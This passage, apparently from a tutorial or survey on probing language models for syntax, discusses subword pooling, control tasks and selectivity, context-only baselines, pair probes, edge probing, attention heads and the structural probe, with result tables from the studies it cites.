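When a model cuts a word into pieces, averaging their vectors is only one way to get a single vector for the word. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine ways of doing this in nine languages. The table gives some of their results for the sixth layer of multilingual BERT, in per cent:

| Target | First piece | Last piece | Average |
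|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| English part of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

Finnish marks case at the end of the noun, so "talo" means "house" and "talossa" means "in the house". If the model splits "talossa" into "talo" and "ssa", the case ending is in the second piece, and a researcher who tested only the first piece might conclude that the model hardly encodes Finnish case. The choice of piece matters far less in English, where the model splits only 14.3% of words, compared with 67.3% in Finnish.

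The average is usually a reasonable choice but not always the best, as with Czech gender. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three methods, especially outside English. They found that the gap between first and last pieces was smaller in higher layers, probably because each layer lets the pieces exchange more information.

In a left-to-right model, the first piece is an even worse choice, because the model computes that piece's vector before it processes the rest of the word. If such a model splits "barks" into "bark" and "s", the vector for "bark" cannot reflect the ending.

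### Words the model has not reached yet

The same limit applies to whole words. Take these two sentences:

> The dog barks.
>
> The dog near the cats barks.

A left-to-right model computes the same vector for "dog" in both. But the grandparent of "dog" is the sentence in the first case and a noun phrase in the second, so any probe on that vector will be wrong about at least one of them. Supertags have the same problem. "Ate" is `S\NP` in "The dog ate." and `(S\NP)/NP` in "The dog ate the fish.", but the model computes the vector for "ate" before it reads what follows, so the vector is the same in both sentences.

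This probably explains much of GPT's poor performance in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, where it was the only left-to-right model. It scored 3.4 points lower than ELMo on parts of speech and 10.6 points lower on supertags, which depend more on the words that follow. But some of the gap may be due to training data, since GPT was trained on lower-cased books and ELMo on news, like the text in the Penn Treebank.

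In a left-to-right model like GPT, information about a word can be easier to read from the vectors of later words than from the word's own vector. Klafka and Ettinger could read the subject's number and gender almost perfectly from GPT's vectors at the subject and at every later word. They could tell whether the subject was animate more easily from the verb and the object than from the subject itself. The object noun's vector seemed to contain more information about the subject than about the object. They probed the final layer, which GPT uses to predict the next word, so the properties of the current word may matter less there. If a probe fails at "dog" in "the dog barks", researchers should therefore also try it at "barks" before concluding that the model lacks the information.

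### When the probe memorises words

A probe can also get a label right by recognising the word. If "dog" is always a noun in the training data, the probe only has to learn which vectors belong to "dog". *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do this.

They give every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. For parts of speech, they draw one of the 45 tags for each word, with common tags drawn more often. "Dog" might get "adverb", and would then count as an adverb in every sentence. Neither context nor grammar helps predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tag of a word that never occurs in the training data.

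Their second control task is for choosing a word's head. The labels are positions, and sentences differ in length, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word one of three rules rather than a fixed position: its head is always itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. If "cats" gets the second rule, its head in the running example is "The". The probe for this task compares the word's vector with every vector in the sentence, so it takes word pairs as input, but its control labels still depend on one word at a time.

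Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

`selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task`

The table shows results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent. The hidden layer has 1,000 units unless otherwise noted. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of vectors.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
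| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Choosing a head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Choosing a head | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the large multilayer probe were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the multilayer probe learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags, reaching 71.2% accuracy on them.

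The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank counts it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two clues, the plural ending and the capital letter, into a category that the vector did not indicate.

Selectivity can change which layer looks best. Here are the linear probe's part-of-speech results for ELMo's two recurrent layers and for an untrained recurrent network that reads ELMo's context-free word vectors. The control scores are calculated from the other two columns.

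| Vectors | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe's accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Its accuracy on layer 2 is barely higher than on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity to predict part of speech, and that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input. On layer 2, the probe must rely more on other information.

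However, layer 2 is more selective only because the probe did worse on the control task there. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the probe's accuracy on layer 2, but it does not show that layer 2 contains more information about parts of speech. For choosing a head, though, the bilinear probe was more accurate on layer 1 and also slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2).

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more general problem with control tasks. A probe's accuracy on them depends both on its ability to memorise and on how easily it can tell words apart in a given set of vectors. If only memorisation mattered, the score should be about the same for any vectors. But a multilayer probe scored 69.6% on the control task with GPT-2 and 45.7% with a copy that had random weights, and a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%. Selectivity is therefore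 most useful for comparing probes on the same vectors, and harder to interpret when the vectors differ.

### Traces of the neighbours

Control tasks cannot detect another shortcut, in which the probe infers a word's syntactic role from neighboring words encoded in its vector. A probe could label "cats" as part of a prepositional phrase if the vector revealed that the two words before it were "near the", even if the vector didn't encode a parse tree.

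Kunz and Kuhlmann tested how much a word's vector reveals about the words around it. They trained probes to name the word at a fixed distance, from three places to the left to three places to the right, using only the vector of the word in the middle. Each probe had one hidden layer of 64 units, about 43,000 training examples and 8,282 words to choose from. The table shows the accuracy for the best layer of each model, in per cent:

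| Word to name | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3 | 43.7 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| Two places away | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Three places away | 14.7 | 12.8 |

BERT's input layer, which has no context, gave only 6% to 12%. The result is above zero because some words are easy to guess from their neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard the figures in the table as conservative, because a probe that confuses "cat" with "cats" is marked wrong, even though knowing that "cat" is nearby would be almost as useful for most syntactic tasks.

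They therefore propose the context-only hypothesis, that the probe learns its task only from the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in word vectors should first be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines don't do so. Static vectors contain no information about neighbours, so beating them may only mean that such information helps. The labels in a control task ignore context, so information about neighbours doesn't affect the score. An untrained network does mix in neighbouring words, but perhaps less usefully than a trained one. Researchers have used a closer comparison for word pairs, in which a convolutional network combines the static vectors of a few nearby words and passes the result to the probe.

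The hypothesis gives another explanation for why different layers are best for different targets. In BERT, the next word was easiest to identify from layer 3 and the previous word from layer 2, while words two and three places away were easiest from layers 6 and 5. Parts of speech depend mostly on adjacent words, while phrases depend mostly on a wider context. Lower layers could therefore be best for parts of speech and middle layers for phrases even if no layer represented a syntax tree.

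Kunz and Kuhlmann expected that if a model encodes syntax in a simple form, its advantage over context-free vectors would grow as the probe gets fewer training examples. They found the opposite with probes that read pairs of words. Below about a thousand examples, BERT's input layer did better than layer 6 at predicting the type of link between two words. This isn't strong evidence against syntax in layer 6. With so few examples, a probe may learn only the easiest cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, which can be predicted just by recognising the word.

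The experiments of Klafka and Ettinger provide some evidence that word vectors contain more than traces of their nearest neighbours. They lengthened their five-word sentences to ones like this:

> The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge.

Probes could still read the number of the subject, "lawyer", from BERT's vectors for "found", four words away, and "judge", nine words away. A probe could read the subject's gender almost perfectly from the noun itself but only about 75% of the time from the other words, while number was easy to read from all of them. This suggests that BERT does not simply copy the identity of a noun like "waitress" into the vectors around it, because gender should then have been as easy to read as number.

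This selection need not be syntactic. Animacy also spread widely, and it is mainly a matter of meaning. In all of these sentences the subject was the second word and the first noun, so the model could have passed on the number of the first noun without identifying the subject. A stricter test would keep the neighbouring words constant and change only the structure:

> The horse raced past the barn.
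>
> The horse raced past the barn fell.

In the first sentence, "raced" is the main verb. In the second, it is a participle describing a horse that somebody raced past the barn. The two words before "raced" and the three after it are the same in both sentences, so a probe that relied only on words up to three places away would have to give "raced" the same label in both. If a probe got a large set of such pairs right, the vector for "raced" would have to reflect the distant word "fell" and what it implies for "raced". Researchers could still disagree about whether the model or the probe had worked out that implication, and some, reasoning from mutual information, deny that there is a real difference between these possibilities.

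### Newer models and other languages

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They used the vector of each word's last piece to predict the word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. Linear probes predicted inflection correctly for over 90% of words in most layers in every language except Turkish, where accuracy was 80% to 90%. Selectivity for inflection was 40 to 60 points. Linear probes were again more selective than multilayer ones, so Hewitt and Liang's finding for ELMo seems to hold for much larger models.

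For lexemes, accuracy started at 80% to 100% in English and fell in the deeper layers, while selectivity stayed close to zero throughout. Li and Subramani attribute the early accuracy to surface correlations. But the lexeme task closely resembles its control task. "Walked" belongs to "walk" in almost every sentence, so in both tasks the probe has to memorise one fixed answer for each word. The difference between the scores should therefore be small, whatever the model encodes.

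High accuracy on inflection from the first layers onwards isn't much evidence of syntax either, since the ending "-ed" is usually enough to identify the past tense without any context. These results show that newer models keep this information through all their layers, a more modest finding than the supertag results for BERT.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control task for six African languages and applied it to seven models of the BERT type. The table gives the selectivity of the best layer for five of the models in three of the languages:

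| Model | Igbo | Hausa | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-base | 6.0 | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| AfroXLMR-large | 7.6 | 16.6 | 42.5 |
| Nguni-XLMR-large | 3.6 | 9.8 | 43.1 |
| AfriBERTa | −0.8 | 14.8 | 30.9 |
| AfroLM | 3.4 | 26.6 | 38.9 |

The small share of Igbo's language family in the training data can't be the main reason for the low Igbo figures, although Aduah and Meyer attribute them to it. AfriBERTa was trained on Igbo text but not on isiXhosa, yet its selectivity is −0.8 for Igbo and 30.9 for isiXhosa. XLM-R-base was trained on no Igbo, yet it did better on Igbo than AfriBERTa and AfroLM.

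The control task may explain much of the difference. A probe can only memorise words that occur in its training data. isiXhosa builds long words from many parts, so a test sentence will contain many words absent from that data, and control accuracy will be low. Igbo words are shorter and recur more often, which makes the control task easier and selectivity lower. Igbo also had the lowest ordinary accuracy in earlier work on the same data, so the models may well be worse at Igbo, but selectivity exaggerates the gap.

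Comparisons between models within one language are safer. For isiXhosa, the two highest figures come from models that researchers had adapted with isiXhosa text. Aduah and Meyer used the first piece of each word and warn that another choice might give different results. isiXhosa marks noun classes with prefixes, so the first piece may be more informative in isiXhosa than in Finnish.

### A label without a link

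When a probe on word vectors beats the lexical baseline and is reasonably selective, a word's category in its context can be read at that word's position. Even a perfect set of labels may leave the tree undecided:

> The dog near the cats in the garden barks.

The phrase "in the garden" can modify either "the cats" or "the dog". Both are noun phrases, so the supertag of "in" is `(NP\NP)/NP` on either reading. The other supertags are also the same, so a probe could get all nine right without information about which animal is in the garden. The dependency trees differ, because "garden" depends on "cats" on one reading and on "dog" on the other.

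Phrase labels contain a little more information. The grandparent of "cats" is a noun phrase ("the cats in the garden") if the cats are in the garden, and a prepositional phrase if they aren't. But on both readings, "garden" itself is a noun inside a noun phrase, inside a prepositional phrase, inside another noun phrase, so its labels don't identify the word it depends on. A researcher could work out that word by comparing the labels of several words, but the comparison would then supply part of the structure.

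## Word pairs: labelling and finding links between two words

A researcher can test whether a model treats "garden" as depending on "cats" or on "dog" by giving the probe the vectors of both words in a suspected link. The method of combining the two vectors limits what the probe can learn.

### Two vectors, one input

The simplest method is to join the vectors end to end. If each has d numbers, the input has 2d. Swapping the words changes the input, so a probe can learn which word is the head. But a linear probe on joined vectors can only add up one contribution from each word:

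`score(h_i, h_j) = a·h_i + b·h_j + c`

The first word contributes the same amount whatever the second word is, which is a serious limitation. Take this sentence:

> The dog barked and the cat slept.

"Dog" is linked to "barked" and "cat" to "slept", but "dog" is not linked to "slept", nor "cat" to "barked". The formula implies that

`score(dog, barked) + score(cat, slept) = score(dog, slept) + score(cat, barked)`

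because both sides add up the same contributions. If linked pairs are to score above zero and unlinked pairs below it, the left side must be positive and the right side negative. The probe will therefore get at least one of the four pairs wrong, however clearly the vectors encode the links.

Multiplying the vectors element by element, written h_i ⊙ h_j, removes this limitation because each word's contribution then depends on the other word. But the product is the same in either order, so a probe given only the product can't distinguish the head from the dependent.

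The difference h_i − h_j changes sign when the words swap places, so it preserves the direction of the link. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) reports that earlier work found that the differences between heads and their dependents cluster by type of link after a learned matrix transforms the vectors. A linear probe on the difference still only adds a separate contribution from each word. Probes for tree distance lose the direction because they measure only the length of the difference.

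A bilinear score multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and learns a weight for each product:

`score(h_i, h_j) = h_iᵀ W h_j`

The smaller BERT's word vectors have 768 numbers each, so the matrix W has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. If all the weights off its diagonal are zero, the score equals that of a linear probe on the element-wise product of the two vectors.

| Combination | Does swapping the words change it? | Can one word's contribution depend on the other, without a hidden layer? |
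|---|---|---|
| Joined vectors | Yes | No |
| Average | No | No |
| Difference | Yes, the signs flip | No |
| Element-wise product | No | Yes |
| Bilinear score | Yes, unless W is symmetric | Yes |

A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two words' concatenated vectors freely, but it can also memorise more easily, as control tasks show. Liu and colleagues instead used a linear probe with the input `[h_i, h_j, h_i ⊙ h_j]`. Concatenation preserves the order of the two words, and the elementwise product lets their vectors interact.

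### Naming a link and finding one

Liu and colleagues used this input for two tasks. In labelling, which they call arc classification, the probe receives a word and its head and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object. In link prediction, or arc prediction, it receives two words and predicts whether the first is the head of the second. Their results for the Penn Treebank are below, in per cent. For the Transformers, each figure comes from the best single layer for that task.

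| Vectors | Link prediction | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 74.1 | 77.5 |
| GPT | 87.0 | 94.2 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 89.0 | 96.1 |
| BERT-large | 89.6 | 96.2 |

Scores on labelling and link prediction are not directly comparable, so they don't show that BERT encodes the types of links better than the links themselves. The two tasks have different numbers of possible answers and different baselines, and a labelling probe also receives part of the tree as input. In "The dog near the cats in the garden barks", "garden" is a nominal modifier whether its head is "cats" or "dog". Only link prediction tests whether BERT encodes which animal is in the garden, because a labelling probe is given the correct head and can label the link correctly without that information.

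The difficulty of link prediction depends on how the unlinked pairs are chosen. For every linked pair, Liu and colleagues made an unlinked one by keeping the dependent and replacing its head with another word chosen at random from the sentence. Half the pairs are therefore linked, so random guessing is 50% accurate.

Many of these false pairs are easy to reject. In "The dog near the cats barks", the true head of "dog" is "barks", and the false heads could be "The", "near", "the" and "cats". Under Universal Dependencies, function words like the first three hardly ever have dependents, so a probe can reject them by recognising the word, without using the vector of "dog". This probably helps explain why static GloVe vectors reach 74.1%. A stricter test would draw false heads only from words that often have dependents, such as "cats".

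Position can also help, since linked words tend to be close together. The input layer of the smaller BERT model encodes each word and its position in the sentence, but not its context. It scored 83.0% on link prediction, against 78.3% for ELMo's input layer, which encodes only the word. On labelling, where position should matter less, BERT's input layer was only 1.4 points ahead.

Using every pair in the sentence creates a class imbalance instead. A sentence of N words has N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N − 1 links, so only 2/N of the pairs are linked. In a 20-word sentence that is 10%, and a probe that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) has a similar imbalance. Its classifiers predicted whether a given word was the subject of the verb. In the sentences with a prepositional phrase, five of the six candidates weren't, so always predicting "no" gave 83% accuracy.

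Word pairs suit left-to-right models better than single words do. GPT scored 10.6 points lower than ELMo on supertags, where the probe had only one vector, but about 2 points lower on each of the pair tasks. A pair probe also reads the later word's vector, which can reflect both words.

### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, converted eight kinds of linguistic analysis to one format, which they called edge probing. Each example has a label and one or two spans (stretches of neighbouring words). A part-of-speech example has one span, which is a single word. A constituent example has one span, which covers a whole phrase. A dependency example has two single-word spans, a word and its head, and the label is their relation. All the spans come from the annotation, so every syntactic task in the set is a labelling task.

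The probe works in four steps:

1. It takes the model's vectors for the words inside the spans and passes each through a learned linear layer.
2. It pools the vectors in each span into one, using a weighted average with learned weights.
3. If there are two spans, it joins their vectors end to end.
4. It passes the result through a two-layer network, which gives every possible label its own probability between 0 and 1.

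The second step separates this method from probing sentence vectors. Because the probe pools only the vectors inside the spans, any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors. This answers the localisation objection for the pair as a whole, though the information could still be in either of the two vectors. For dependencies, each span is a single word, so there is nothing to pool.

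Tenney and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the probe predicts). For BERT and GPT, each vector in this table is a weighted mixture of all layers, with weights learned for each task. The lexical baseline uses each model's own context-free vectors, except for CoVe, a recurrent network trained to translate, where it uses GloVe vectors.

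| Model | Dependencies, lexical | Dependencies, full | Constituents, lexical | Constituents, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 75.0 | 83.6 | 56.1 | 81.6 |
| ELMo | 80.4 | 93.9 | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT | 77.7 | 94.1 | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| BERT-base | 80.1 | 95.1 | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| BERT-large | 80.2 | 95.4 | 69.0 | 87.0 |

Context adds 13.5 points to ELMo's score on labelling dependencies and 15.2 to BERT-large's. But most of the score comes from the words themselves, as expected, because the probe is given pairs that are already known to be linked. If "the" and "dog" are linked, the label is almost certainly "determiner".

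Tenney and colleagues built a local baseline to see how much of the gain needed distant context. They added a convolutional layer to ELMo's context-free vectors, combining each word's vector with those of up to two neighbours on either side. They report that this baseline captured 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on dependencies, parts of speech and the core semantic roles (who did what to whom). They presumably mean its gain over the lexical baseline, since the lexical baseline alone reaches 86% of ELMo's score on dependencies. On that reading, words further away account for only about 1.4 to 2.7 points of the 13.5-point gain on dependencies. On constituents, the local baseline matched ELMo.

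For a pair of words, however, a local baseline can include much of the sentence. In "The dog near the cats barks", the window around "dog" is "The dog near the" and the window around "barks" is "the cats barks", so together they contain the whole sentence. The windows leave no gap whenever there are at most four words between the pair. The baseline's success therefore shows that a small trained network can work out most relations from the words around the pair, not that ELMo's vectors encode only local information.

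Pairs of words that are further apart give clearer evidence of what a model learned in training. ELMo's F1 score on dependencies was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words. The scores of the local baselines and of a version of ELMo with random weights above the input layer fell rapidly with distance. Training must therefore have taught ELMo to carry useful information across these distances. The average score hardly reflects this because most links are short.

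In a follow-up, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave the probe BERT's layers cumulatively, starting with the input layer, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. On average, parts of speech became predictable first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). But for many tasks, the largest improvements came in the first seven of BERT-large's 24 layers. They suspect that shortcuts explain these early improvements, since many of the labels can be guessed from shallow statistics. An early layer may therefore score well on dependencies only because many of the word pairs are easy.

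### Whether the probe needs both words

A probe that receives two vectors may be using only one. In a dependency tree, every word except the root has exactly one head, so the type of link is a property of the dependent. If the vector of "dog" encodes that the word is a subject, a probe can predict the label "subject" without using the vector of "barks". This is quite likely with contextual vectors, since Klafka and Ettinger found that one word's vector can contain a good deal of information about the other words in the sentence.

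Müller-Eberstein and colleagues relied on this property when they built DepProbe, a linear probe that produces labelled trees. One part of it estimates distances between words, and the other predicts the type of link from the dependent's vector alone:

`p(relation | word i) = softmax(L·h_i)`

This second part assigned the correct one of 37 relations to about 86% of the words in the English Web Treebank, using layer 7 of multilingual BERT. On an earlier version of the same treebank, the linear pair probe of Liu and colleagues scored 93.4% with the best layer of an English BERT of the same size, and 72.7% with two GloVe vectors. One contextual vector thus gave much higher accuracy than two static ones, and somewhat lower accuracy than two contextual ones.

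The remaining seven points don't measure what the head's vector adds. The two BERT models had different training data, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues included punctuation marks, which are easy to label. A proper test would use the same model and the same examples throughout, and train the probe several times with different inputs:

| Input for the link between "dog" and "barks" | What it measures |
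|---|---|
| Contextual vectors of both words | The usual score |
| Contextual vector of "dog" only | What the dependent's vector gives away |
| Contextual vector of "barks" only | What the head's vector gives away |
| Contextual vector of "dog", static vector of "barks" | What the dependent's vector gives away to a probe that also has the head's identity |

This control, which gives the probe only one word of the pair, follows from the argument but is not a standard part of pair probing. In the dependency tasks of Liu and colleagues and of Tenney, Xia and colleagues, the probe always received both words. If a probe labelled relations as well from the dependent's vector alone as from the pair, the result would be evidence about word vectors and would not show how the model relates two words.

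Liu and colleagues' sampling for link prediction already includes half of this control. Every dependent occurs once with its true head and once with a false one, so a probe that reads only the dependent can't score above 50%. A probe that reads only the candidate head can still exceed 50% by learning to reject words like "the", so its score should be the baseline.

Beating the baseline still wouldn't prove that the vectors encode a link. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a word's contextual vector often reveals which words are next to it. A probe could use the vector of "The" to infer that the next word is "dog", check that the other vector belongs to "dog", and label the two as linked because adjacent words often are. False pairs should therefore be as close together in the sentence as true ones.

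*Picking BERT's Brain* is a precedent for the last row of the table. It joined BERT's vector for a pronoun to the static GloVe vector of another word in the sentence, and a classifier had to decide whether the pronoun referred to that word. Any information from context must therefore come from the pronoun's vector. The design doesn't remove the lexical shortcut, though, because the classifier could still learn that some words are more likely antecedents than others.

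### Pairs the probe has met before

If "the" and "dog" occur as a linked pair in the training data, a probe can memorise the link and repeat it in the test. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked 17 datasets for this, including those of Liu and colleagues. They counted the test examples that also occurred in the training data and always had the same label there. In the Penn Treebank, these made up 62% of the test examples for labelling and 68% for link prediction. In the smaller English Web Treebank, the figures were 38% and 42%.

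They then removed these examples from the test data and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. The table shows the accuracy on the remaining Penn Treebank examples, in per cent:

| Task | Probe | BERT | Random weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Linear | 78.58 | 33.59 | 44.99 |
| Labelling | One hidden layer | 86.85 | 44.12 | 42.73 |
| Link prediction | Linear | 64.45 | 63.14 | 1.31 |
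| Link prediction | One hidden layer | 86.72 | 80.05 | 6.67 |

Ray Choudhury and Kalra investigated why untrained networks often do nearly as well as trained ones in edge probing, and concluded that memorisation was largely responsible. Their labelling results support this. The percentage drops they report imply that the linear probe scored about 87% with the trained network and 53% with the untrained one on the full test data, so filtering the data widened the gap from 34 points to 45.

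For link prediction, filtering only slightly narrowed the already small gap between trained and random weights, from about 2.6 to 1.3 points with the linear probe and from 7.8 to 6.7 with the probe that had a hidden layer. With RoBERTa, the linear probe did slightly better on random weights than on trained ones (64.20% against 63.93%). Taken at face value, the linear results suggest that BERT's vectors contain almost no accessible information about which words are linked.

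The way the vectors were combined is a more likely explanation. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the two words' vectors, so their linear probe had no information about word order, and each word contributed to the result independently of the other. Such a probe will fail on sentences like "The dog barked and the cat slept", whatever BERT encodes. Before filtering, their probe scored about 69% with BERT's last layer. Liu and colleagues, whose input included the element-wise product of the two vectors, got 85.9% from the last layer of the same model on the same treebank, and 74.1% from static GloVe vectors. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but adding a hidden layer, which can recover some of the interaction between the two words, also raised the filtered score by 22 points.

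Imbalanced labels can also bias results. In one coreference dataset, 78% of the test pairs did not refer to the same thing, and removing the memorisable pairs raised the linear probes' accuracy. After Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the labels, removing those pairs lowered accuracy, as expected.

Removing repeated pairs doesn't stop a probe from memorising single words. Even if "the" and "zebra" never occurred together in training, the probe may have learned that "the" is a determiner in any pair. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026), which concerns relations of meaning such as "is the opposite of", uses a stricter split for its bilinear classifier, in which no member of a training pair occurs in any test pair. A syntax probe could use this split for nouns and verbs, but the test would lose almost every link that involves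 a common function word, since a word like "the" is bound to occur in the training data.

### Attention weights

Transformers already compute scores for pairs of words, so a researcher can look for links without training a probe. The scores come from attention heads, the components that move information between words. (These "heads" have nothing to do with the head of a word in a dependency tree.) As Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, describe it, each attention head turns every word's vector into a query q and a key k by multiplying it by two learned matrices. The weight that word i gives to word j is

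`α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l)`

The weights from word i add up to 1 and determine how much each word contributes to the attention head's output for word i. If Q and K are the two matrices, then q_i·k_j equals `h_iᵀ(QᵀK)h_j`, which is a bilinear score like the one above. But the model learned this matrix while learning to predict words, without any parse trees.

The usual measure is dependency accuracy, which Limisiewicz and Mareček define separately for each type of link and each direction. It is the share of links of that type for which the word at one end gives its largest weight to the word at the other end:

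`accuracy = (links i–j where j has the largest weight from i) / (all links i–j of that type)`

The subject link in "The dog near the cats barks" can be tested in either direction, by checking whether "dog" gives its largest attention weight to "barks" or whether "barks" gives its largest to "dog". Only the second test is possible in a left-to-right model, because "dog" can't give any weight to a later word.

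Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, tried to extract whole syntax trees from single attention heads. They trained seven models to translate from English, each with six layers of eight attention heads, and tested them on 1,000 parsed English sentences. For each attention head, they computed the tree with the largest total attention weight, starting from the correct root, and counted the share of words attached to the correct syntactic head.

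The best result was 38.87%, from one attention head in the English–Chinese model. Trees from random weights scored 10.1%, and a supervised parser scored 88.22%. But linking each word to the next scored 35.08%, and the researchers noticed that the better trees mostly followed this pattern. The best result is less than four points above that and is the highest of 336 scores, so it is poor evidence that any single attention head encodes a tree.

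Clark and colleagues had more success when they looked for one type of link at a time. They tested all 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT on the Penn Treebank and compared the best with a fixed rule, such as "the head is always the next word", choosing the best rule for each relation. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
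| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The attention heads for determiners and direct objects do far better than any fixed rule, without any training on parse trees. The result for subjects is much weaker. For nouns that modify nouns, the head's score of 70.4% is no better than that of always choosing the next word. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) likewise found heads in BERT and RoBERTa that specialise in particular relations, but none that did much better than a trivial baseline on whole parses.

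These specialized attention heads can't parse a sentence on their own, because using the one for direct objects requires already knowing that the word is a direct object, which is what labelling is meant to determine. Combining the heads without that knowledge requires a trained probe. Clark and colleagues trained one that weights all 144 attention heads according to the GloVe vectors of the two words, so that it can give more weight to the determiner head when one of the words is "the". The probe identified the correct syntactic head for 77% of words.

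*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave a linear probe only the 144 attention weights from one word to another. The probe was 85.8% accurate at detecting whether two words were linked, with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and 71.9% accurate at identifying which of 30 relations linked them. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, GloVe vectors did better at labelling links (77.5%) than at predicting them (74.1%). The comparison is rough, because the annotation schemes and perhaps the unlinked pairs differ. But it makes sense that attention weights are better for finding links and word identity is better for naming them, since the relation between "the" and a noun is obvious from the words, while which noun "the" belongs to depends on the sentence.

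## From word pairs to whole trees

A probe that judges each pair of words separately may not produce a tree. For "The dog near the cats barks", it makes fifteen yes-or-no decisions, one for each pair. The result is a tree only if the accepted links connect all six words without forming a loop, which takes exactly five links. Suppose the probe accepts dog–barks, cats–dog and cats–barks. Each link is plausible by itself, but the three form a loop, so at least one must be wrong. The probe might also reject every link to "near" and leave it unattached. Fifteen yes-or-no decisions have 2^15 = 32,768 possible outcomes, of which only 6^4 = 1,296, or about 4%, are undirected trees connecting all six words.

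Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's vectors represent entire syntax trees. Their probe predicts how far apart each pair of words is in the tree, and a separate procedure then builds the tree from those distances.

### The structural probe

The probe is a single matrix B. It multiplies the difference between two word vectors by B and takes the squared length of the result as the predicted tree distance:

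`d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²`

The prediction is never negative and doesn't depend on the order of the two words, which is also true of tree distance. Training adjusts B to bring the predictions close to the true tree distances T(i, j) in a collection of parsed sentences:

`minimise over B:  Σ over sentences of (1/N²) · Σ over pairs of |T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|`

N is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by N² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

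The same B has to work for every sentence. For one sentence, a suitable matrix almost always exists, because if the six word vectors are linearly independent, some B will map them to any six points, including points that give the right tree. Success is informative only because the researchers fix B after training and then test it on new sentences.

The predicted distances become a tree through the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from shortest to longest and accept each one unless it would close a loop. This procedure returns a tree whatever the distances are, so the fact that the output is a tree is no evidence about the model. The evidence is in how many links are right, which is what the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) measures:

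`UUAS = true links recovered / all links in the true tree`

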